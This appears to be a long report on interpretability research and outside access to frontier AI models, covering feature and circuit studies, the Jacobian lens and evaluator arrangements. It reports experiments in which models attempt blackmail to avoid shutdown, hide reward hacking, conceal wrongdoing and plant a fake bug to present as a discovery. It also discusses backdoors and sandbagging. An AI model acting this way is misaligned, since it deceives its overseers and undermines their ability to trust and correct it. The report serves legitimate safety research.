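Governments can control closed models much more easily than open ones. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control directive covering Claude Fable 5 took effect, and Anthropic suspended access to the model until 1 July. A directive could not have cut off access to an open model three days after its release, because copies would already have been on computers around the world. People who fear misuse see this as the main argument against open weights, but it is also a strong argument in their favour for researchers, who could lose access to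 a closed model halfway through an experiment.

### Which models matter most to study

Ranked by tokens, the first candidate for study is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which processed almost a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 5 October (41 trillion of 172 trillion). Researchers can study DeepSeek's open models without permission, so on this measure the main obstacles to research are computing cost and missing tools.

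Anthropic's models rank first by spending, and Claude Opus 5.5 alone accounted for about 14% of spending on Vercel's gateway in October. Customers spend the most on work such as coding agents and back-office tasks, so spending is a better guide than token counts to where mistakes are costly. Someone who wants to prevent expensive or dangerous errors should therefore focus more on the models that customers spend the most on, and outsiders can't get those models' weights.

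The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have the most users, but investment is going toward models that don't exist yet or that only their developers can use.

On all four measures, the leading model is likely to change before a research project ends. A model with a half-life of about six weeks can lose most of its users between an experiment and its publication. A study of today's most-used model is therefore more useful if its findings carry over to the next model in the same family, or if the tools are fast enough for researchers to repeat the work on that model.

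## What developers have found inside their own closed models

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can run whatever experiments they like on their own models, because they have the weights, the GPUs and engineers to build the tools. But the detailed studies they publish usually cover a model that is already months old, and often not their most capable one. Most of the studies described here come from Anthropic.

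### Features and circuits

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle model in a family of three, on 4 March 2024. On 21 May it published a study that used three sparse autoencoders, the largest with 34 million features, to break down activations from a layer in the middle of the model. *8 posts tagged “interpretability”* (Willison, 2025) highlights one feature for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise. To test whether features affect behaviour, Anthropic's researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought the bridge into nearly every answer, including a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels.

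Anthropic let the public chat with the altered model for about a day. It published many example features but did not release the autoencoders. The autoencoders' reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

OpenAI followed on 6 June with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features for GPT-4. By then GPT-4 was almost 15 months old and OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-4o. To measure how much the features missed, OpenAI ran GPT-4 on the autoencoder's reconstructions of its activations instead of the real ones. GPT-4 then did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI published the code, autoencoders for the tiny GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing GPT-4's features. As Willison noted, the website showed only 65,536 of them (0.4%), with example texts from a public dataset instead of OpenAI's own training data.

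A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released the previous November. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, built from about 30 million features. They then calculated, one prompt at a time, how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California in the original model, the answer changed to Sacramento.

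Anthropic reported that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Outsiders got the papers with interactive diagrams and, two months later, a software library for tracing circuits in small open models.

In June 2025, OpenAI published another interpretability study, of GPT-4o, which was then 13 months old. Training the model to give bad advice in one narrow area, such as health, made it behave badly in many others. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature they called a toxic persona. Boosting this feature in the original model produced bad answers, and suppressing it in the retrained model made them less common.

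*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published by a Google DeepMind team in January 2026, describes probes that read Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs did poorly on prompts much longer than those in training, so the team developed new ones that handled long prompts better. The findings informed the probes Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Such probes detect harmful requests but don't explain how the model would answer them.

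### How the Jacobian lens works

The most detailed recent study is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 6 July 2026. The researchers ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, and repeated the main ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

They wanted to read the concepts that a model is using but hasn't written down. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, links every token in the model's vocabulary to a direction in its activations. Suppose someone slightly changes the activation vector *h* at one layer and token position. This also changes the vector *h′* that the model computes in its last layer, both at that position and at later ones. The matrix of these rates of change is called a Jacobian, and the lens uses its average over many positions and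 a thousand prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h′*/∂*h*

The model already has a matrix *W* that turns last-layer vectors into a score for each token. The lens can therefore score any earlier activation with

softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

where "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are the words that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point.

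The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept with how the model is about to use it in that prompt. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies *W* directly to the activation. Its results agree with those of the Jacobian lens in the last few layers but are much less readable in early ones.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence. The lens showed "nine" in some of the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

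The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many separate brain processes can use it, but readers can judge the experiments without this comparison to the brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, stresses that the results don't show whether Claude is conscious.

### Swapping one concept for another

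To test whether the model uses the concepts that the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one for another and watched what happened to the answer. Let *V* be a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for the two words. The vector *c* = *V*⁺*h*, where *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, contains two numbers, one for how much of each direction is present. Exchanging those numbers gives *c′*, and the new activation is

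*h* + *V*(*c′* − *c*)

Anything in *h* outside the two directions stays the same.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered "6".

They repeated this on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

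The swap might instead have changed the answer directly, if the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

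Two other examples matter for the later attempt to repeat the work. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. Before Sonnet 4.5 began the second line of a couplet, the lens showed the planned rhyme "fight". Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the plan also affected the word before the rhyme.

Much of what the model does does not depend on these directions. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model said French when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

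The directions active at any one time account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Removing the ten strongest directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected scores on multiple-choice tests or sentiment classification. The lens therefore captures an important part of the computation but misses most of the rest.

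The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name. For example, prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up only as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". In a broader test across countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Most of the failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected. The researchers could not make sense of some readouts.

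### Looking for hidden motives

Anthropic's main practical interest is what a model leaves unsaid during safety tests. In one test, an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Sonnet 4.5 didn't blackmail him in any of 180 runs. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, so the model may have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

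Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 such tokens and ran the test again. The model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, has doubts about this result. He explains them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. Removing the direction for "fake" may only stop the model from writing the word. A model reads its own reasoning as it writes, so leaving out a remark about a test could change its later behaviour even if it still recognised the test internally. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted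 blackmail even in the runs where it didn't mention a test.

A cleaner check used a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. The researchers therefore knew what the model was hiding, which they don't for an ordinary model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the model's lens readouts even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without that training, and neither word appeared with the logit lens. Nanda was impressed, but warned that this kind of training can make a model represent its trained-in subject all the time, which would make the hidden goal unusually easy to find.

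The researchers also got an idea for training from the lens. They took unfinished tasks from Anthropic's training environments, inserted a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on good answers to that question. The model's dishonesty score when reporting on invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though the test tasks never asked for reflection. Removing 176 directions related to ethics raised the score to 0.22. Nanda liked the experiment but pointed out that researchers could also have arrived at it from other theories of how models work.

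### Analyses published with a release

Developers release many new models with a system card, a long report on capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Sonnet 4.5 already included experiments on the model's internal awareness of being tested. By 2026 the sections on model internals had become substantial.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has about 30 pages on the model's internals. They cover activations recorded during training, destructive actions, attempts to cover up wrongdoing, and awareness of being tested. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February and published the card on 7 April, the day it announced the model. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners for work on cyber defence, so most readers of the analysis couldn't prompt the model.

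*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, reports that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from late in training. Anthropic then used gradients to find features that influenced the model's behavior, including ones labeled "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The *claude mythos alignment welfare system card* (2026) reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active when early versions hid what they had done. These versions did so in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions.

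Such a feature is evidence that the model represented concealment, but a model might also represent concealment while reading about someone else hiding something. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a more direct experiment. Anthropic looked for signals that the model had recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed them to see whether its behaviour changed.

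The card for Anthropic's next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a section with the same title, "White-box analyses of model internals". These analyses now seem to be a routine part of Anthropic's releases.

### How long after release the studies appeared

| Model | Released | Study | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | Features | 21 May 2024 | 2.6 months |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Features | 6 June 2024 | 15 months |
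| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 November 2024 | Circuit tracing | 27 March 2025 | 5 months |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Toxic persona feature | 18 June 2025 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Jacobian lens | 6 July 2026 | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Jacobian lens, audit examples | 6 July 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to partners only | System card | 7 April 2026 | None |

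The table leaves out other in-house work, so it can't show whether delays are getting longer. The delays are also longer than the research itself took. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, for example, were already discussing the Jacobian lens results with Anthropic at the end of May, more than five weeks before publication.

Detailed studies lag behind model releases, although system cards keep pace. In the nine months between Sonnet 4.5's release and the July paper, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. The frontier gains about 11 ECI points in nine months at its recent pace. This lag is much smaller than Gemma 2 9B's 40 points, but slightly larger than the open–closed gap of about 8.

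By July 2026, outsiders could probably download a model about as capable as Sonnet 4.5, since Kimi K2.6 had caught up with GPT-5, released only seven weeks before Sonnet 4.5.

Access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee that researchers will understand how it works. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow. The circuit-tracing team had full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku and still couldn't explain how it handled most of the prompts they tried.

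Companies also choose what to publish, and they have commercial reasons to leave out findings that reveal how they train their models or make a product look unsafe. Anthropic does publish some unflattering results. In one test before the release of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug. But outsiders can't tell how many transcripts the researchers looked through to find such clear examples. Nanda expects many false positives and asks for more data on how often the lens is wrong.

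### Repeating the work on open models

Anthropic kept the Claude weights and activations to itself, but it released code for the Jacobian lens and worked with the website Neuronpedia on a demonstration with open models. It also gave Nanda an advance draft. He and two junior researchers tried the method on the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B and reported that the core claims held. The individual results were more mixed:

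- Swapping the word that the model was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction.
- Telling the model to think about something brought it into the lens readout with moderate success.
- The tests on other languages and on misspelled words worked.
- On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better.
- The tests on rhymes and on arithmetic failed.

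The fourth result is the most important, because in Claude the difference between those two swaps was the main evidence against the simpler explanation. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris are closely related inside the model. He says the rhyme and arithmetic failures may be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being weaker. These explanations are reasonable but untested. The replication supports using the lens to read concepts from an open model, but it is much weaker evidence that Qwen uses those concepts to reason, as Claude appears to.

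Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". His team also found that the lens showed these tokens on ambiguous sentences, such as a line that could be prose or the start of a song. The Claude paper didn't report anything like this. Early tests suggest that the tokens help the model settle on a reading, though Nanda calls the finding preliminary.

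The method needs little enough computing power for many outside groups to use it. Anthropic averaged over a thousand prompts, but its tests showed that ten work almost as well, and Nanda's main replication used 25. He also tried the method on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with four prompts, which took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. By contrast, a sparse autoencoder can need terabytes of stored activations for a single layer. Hugging Face's *J-Space* walks readers through a small example on an open model.

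Anthropic also used its 2025 circuit-tracing library to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and outside researchers can use the same code. Both models are probably far smaller than any Claude model, so the lessons about Claude are limited.

So outsiders can adopt a method within weeks, but they can't check the findings about a particular closed model. Only Anthropic can rerun the blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5 with those directions removed, or let others do it.

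## How outsiders could study closed models without downloading them

A developer can keep a model's weights private and still run outsiders' experiments on the model and send back the results. In such arrangements, which researchers call structured access, approved outsiders work on the model through a controlled interface or at the developer's offices. By late 2026, a few organisations had gained this kind of access to closed models, nearly always to assess safety.

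### The case for deeper access

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager investigated which kinds of access outside researchers need. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety auditors need to do more than send prompts and read replies. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, built on both works in January 2026.

The main argument for giving outside evaluators access to a model's activations is that nobody can try every prompt. If a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, an evaluator who can only send prompts will miss it unless one of them contains the trigger. An evaluator with access to activations can change the model's internal state directly, without finding a prompt that would produce that state. Probes may also help to detect sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly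 on a test.

Deeper access can also correct false alarms, because evaluators who know more about a model can design better tests. If outsiders keep access to a fixed version of the model, a second group can repeat the first group's work, and the developer can't report only its best runs.

The evidence for these benefits comes from open models, on which internal methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public information, no external evaluator had tried such methods on a closed model. There is little reason to think they would fail on one. But altering a model's activations can produce behaviour that no real prompt would, so evaluators would have to show that what they found could happen in normal use.

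### Four designs

The simplest design is an API that returns activations along with the text. If it also accepts changed activations, researchers can do both probing and patching remotely, on questions they choose. But it doesn't let them study the weights, and it exposes more raw data than the other designs. The activations reveal details of the model's design, and a large collection of them could help a competitor imitate the model or reconstruct parts of it.

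In the second design, researchers submit an experiment and the developer's server runs it, as NDIF does for open models. The server returns only the requested results, so researchers could even train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations without downloading them. The developer has to check that the submitted code doesn't extract more than it should.

Researchers also expose their tests to the developer, who could train the next model to pass them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in 2025 that external evaluation therefore needs privacy on both sides. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that hide data even from its operator, could provide some of this privacy. But Charnock and colleagues consider such tools too slow and cumbersome for large computations so far.

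In the third design, researchers work inside the company on its equipment. They can in principle do whatever an employee can, including reading training code, comparing checkpoints and asking engineers what they tried. This is the best design for questions that nobody thought of in advance. However, it also exposes trade secrets unrelated to the model under study, and visitors will still know those secrets after they leave.

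A narrower option is to limit access to an isolated room or team. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, proposes showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarise material that even those auditors may not see. This works for checking a specific claim, such as whether the developer removed certain data before training, but it is poorly suited to exploratory research. Everyone outside the room also has to trust the few people inside or the AI's summary.

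### Theft, trade secrets, cost and misuse

Developers' most serious worry is that someone could use internal access to work out the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues accept that activations and gradients make this easier, and that in the worst case an attacker might succeed. They recommend keeping the weights on the developer's servers and logging what each user does.

A limit on how much data a researcher can download would also help. With a limit of 1 GB, for example, nobody could copy the 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B, but researchers could still download an enormous number of patching results, which are a few bytes each. They couldn't download the activations needed to train a sparse autoencoder, so they would have to train it on the server. The limit wouldn't protect the model's design, since a description of the architecture fits on a page.

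Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the facts a company most wants to hide may be the ones needed to judge risk. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, this overlap has led to arguments and redactions in past dealings with the companies. Developers also fear that an evaluator will carry knowledge to a rival. Reuters reports that developers have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once.

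Access also takes staff time, since someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person to reduce this work. The last worry is misuse, because evaluators often need a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and a dishonest evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. The proposed safeguards are mostly ordinary security measures, such as background checks and accounts that expire.

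Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can probably manage all these risks, partly because other industries already do. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because leaked model weights would give competitors a developer's main product, unlike company accounts leaked by a financial auditor.

### Two scales of access and assurance

Both January 2026 papers divide evaluations into levels, but they measure different things. Charnock and colleagues rank what the evaluator receives:

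- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and more detail about the developer's own tests.
- AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, details of the training data, and more than 20 business days to work.

The paper describes AL2 as clearly within developers' reach today. For interpretability, though, the important step is from AL2 to AL3, because AL2 doesn't include activations. A developer could therefore follow the paper's near-term advice in full without making patching experiments possible.

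The four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The first is the best of current practice, and the second, which relies less on the company's word, is a near-term goal for leading developers. The third and fourth aren't feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would gain work from such audits. Casper and Homewood worked on both papers, so the agreement between them isn't independent support.

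### What evaluators received before September 2026

Until then, evaluators mostly got black-box access and little time. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 before release had about a week, while under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for outside evaluators at the time. Some evaluators could read the model's full chain of thought or use versions with fewer safeguards. All of them signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications. Payment never depended on the result. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the British and American government institutes, AISI and CAISI, several versions of the filters that block harmful requests, along with details of how their safeguards worked.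 This is more access than a customer gets, but it concerns safeguards more than the model's internal computations.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a closer investigation at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They were first given two days, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They still didn't have time to read all the material, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

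### The September 2026 commitments

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month, leading developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

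Evaluators quickly published conditions for working inside AI companies. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter arguing that evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company they assess. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI set out seven principles of its own, which include time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

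Anthropic's first choice, Faculty, didn't fit the letter's conditions well. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Anthropic's next step was closer to the original promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

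Control over publication was disputed from the start. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removes only confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose any major redactions.

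Informal contact also led to a dispute. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make them less useful to evaluators.

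### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company that specialises in interpretability.

| Organisation | Task | What it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, training results |
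| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with full chains of thought, test transcripts, safety documents |

This access is much more than earlier evaluators had, but less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

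Apollo has six people and four months to assess safety at OpenAI. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, raises security risks or would reveal intellectual property, but it can't withhold information just because it is unflattering. OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

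Evaluators can at least be open about their limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the evaluators' right to explain their working conditions publicly as essential. That way, if OpenAI redacts the evidence for a conclusion, readers will know how much they are taking on trust.

Of the four assessments, Goodfire's matters most for interpretability because it is the only one built around model internals. It may also be the first announced case of outsiders doing interpretability research on a frontier developer's unreleased models. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the work looks a lot like contract work, but he welcomes it because it gives OpenAI more help with interpretability. It would be a weak basis for an independent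 verdict on OpenAI's models, but it can still show whether outsiders' methods work on them.

### Legal duties

The September 2026 commitments are voluntary, and CNBC describes evaluators as filling a gap left by the lack of US federal regulation. A company could end most of these arrangements when the current contracts run out.

The European Union's code of practice commits developers that sign it to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Signing is optional, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues read the code as requiring at least black-box access before release, including to versions with few safeguards. They think access to activations goes beyond the current state of the art, so a developer may offer it but usually doesn't have to. They acknowledge that the code's wording leaves room for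 disagreement.

The AI Act also allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model for its own evaluations, through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. Neither this power nor the code of practice entitles academics to access for their own research.

### Access for research

An audit answers a question about one developer, such as whether its monitoring would catch a model that hides its intentions. It can be useful even if the evidence stays confidential, as long as people trust the auditor. Researchers have to persuade people who don't know them, so they need to publish their data and let others repeat the experiment. They also need to be able to change the question when the first results are strange.

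The current terms suit audits much better than research into new interpretability methods. Six weeks is enough to review a set of tests, but a new method can take many months to develop. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish any results about that model, although the full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A finding about that model might prevent an accident, but other interpretability researchers couldn't build on it.

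None of the announced arrangements lets outside researchers in general propose experiments on a closed model's internals and publish the results. The most practical first step would probably be a server that runs submitted experiments on an older closed model. Theft of an older model would harm the developer less, because most customers would have stopped using it, and a limit on downloads would make the full model very difficult to copy. The model would also have to stay available unchanged for a year or more so that others could check the results.

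Publishing results about old models should be easier too, because OpenAI's contract excerpts from 2025 and its terms for Transluce both put the tightest restrictions on results from unreleased models. A developer could keep an old model's architecture hidden and return only the results of each experiment, which would help protect any design details the model shares with its successors.

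## Whether findings carry over between model sizes, architectures and training methods

Outsiders who can't experiment on a closed model study another one instead, and their results are only useful for safety if they also hold for other models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats this as a sampling problem. Pollsters need some reason to believe that the people they question resemble the whole country. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 rarely specify which population of models they want to describe, or why GPT-2 should represent it.

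Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, its initial weights and its training data, any of which might affect the mechanisms it learns. Models from one family share much of this, so they aren't independent samples. By a standard formula for clustered samples, *n* models whose results have a correlation of *ρ* with one another are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, six sizes of Pythia amount to 1.2 independent models.

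### How the sample differs from the frontier

| | Commonly studied models | Recent frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Mostly under 10 billion parameters | Hundreds of billions or more in the largest open models, rarely disclosed for closed ones |
| Attention | In older models, each head has its own keys and values | Usually, groups of heads share them |
| Parameters used per token | All | Often a fraction (mixture of experts) |
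| Training after the first stage | None, or instruction tuning | Extensive reinforcement learning |
| Reasoning | Immediate answer | Often long written reasoning first |
| Input | Text | Text, images and sometimes sound |

Whether differences between models matter depends on what researchers hope to carry over. A method such as activation patching can work on a new model even if everything it finds there is different. A general kind of mechanism can recur in many models. One example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next, so that "A B … A" is more likely to continue with "B". A specific circuit is the least likely to carry over, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even if two models have the same design and training data, the sixth head of a layer need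 not do the same job in both.

Two models can also share a mechanism in some respects but not others. Trott lists five respects: what a component does, where it is, when it develops in training, how it interacts with other components, and which region of weight space it occupies. He tested position and timing on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. A head's score on a sentence is the average attention it gives from each token after the first to the token just before it.

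Trott calculated this score at 16 stages of training for four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points per size. Such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, at every size. A single curve based only on the number of steps explained 95% of the variation in the models' strongest heads. The heads' positions varied much more, so timing carried over better than location, though Trott tested only a very simple operation in small models trained on the same data.

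### Four circuits followed through training

The broadest evidence for transfer comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, who traced circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four tasks:

- Indirect objects: complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
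- Pronouns: continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he".
- Greater-than: complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- Agreement: follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is".

Tigges and colleagues measured performance on each task as the difference between the model's scores or probabilities for right and wrong answers. At each checkpoint, they estimated the importance of every connection using a gradient-based method related to attribution patching. They then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from an altered prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

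Models of most sizes learned a given task after a similar number of training tokens, and the attention heads involved appeared at about the same time. For example, the heads that copy the correct name in the indirect-object task emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. The set of heads performing the task changed later in training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names at about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but other heads took over and performance held steady.

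The algorithm for identifying indirect objects was more stable than the particular heads that carried it out. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this information on, and a last group copies the other name or makes the repeated one less likely. For each step, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of disabling the relevant heads by the effect of disabling everything that could influence that step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. However, the smallest model lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repetition. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

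Attention heads that suppress repeated words had opposite effects in two model families. In GPT-2 small, where researchers first described the indirect-object circuit, these heads hurt performance by making the correct name less likely. In Pythia, they helped because they suppressed the wrong name.

These results suggest that a general algorithm can carry over between models, at least within one family and on tasks that small models can do. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may have more possible solutions, so models might differ more in how they solve them.

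Lists of specific attention heads carry over poorly even between stages of one model's training. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tracked factual recall in OLMo-7B as it trained. Heads that contributed to many kinds of token stayed fairly consistent, but heads that served only the answer to a particular fact changed more. Of all the heads that had this answer-only role at either 838 billion tokens or the end of training (about 2.7 trillion), only 20% had it at both points.

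Further training causes a similar problem. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) tested how well a circuit located in advance predicts which components further training needs to update. On arithmetic, updating only the located components worked best with about 3,000 to 3,500 of them, nearly 80% of all candidates, so a circuit small enough to understand left out components that mattered later.

### Circuit analysis on a 70-billion-parameter model

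Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried the usual interpretability methods on Chinchilla, the company's closed 70-billion-parameter model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* examines how Chinchilla, when answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, finds the letter of the right answer once it has identified the answer's text.

| Chinchilla size | Accuracy, choosing the letter | Accuracy, scored on the answer's text |
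|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model had some of the knowledge but couldn't match it to a letter. The team therefore had to study the 70B model.

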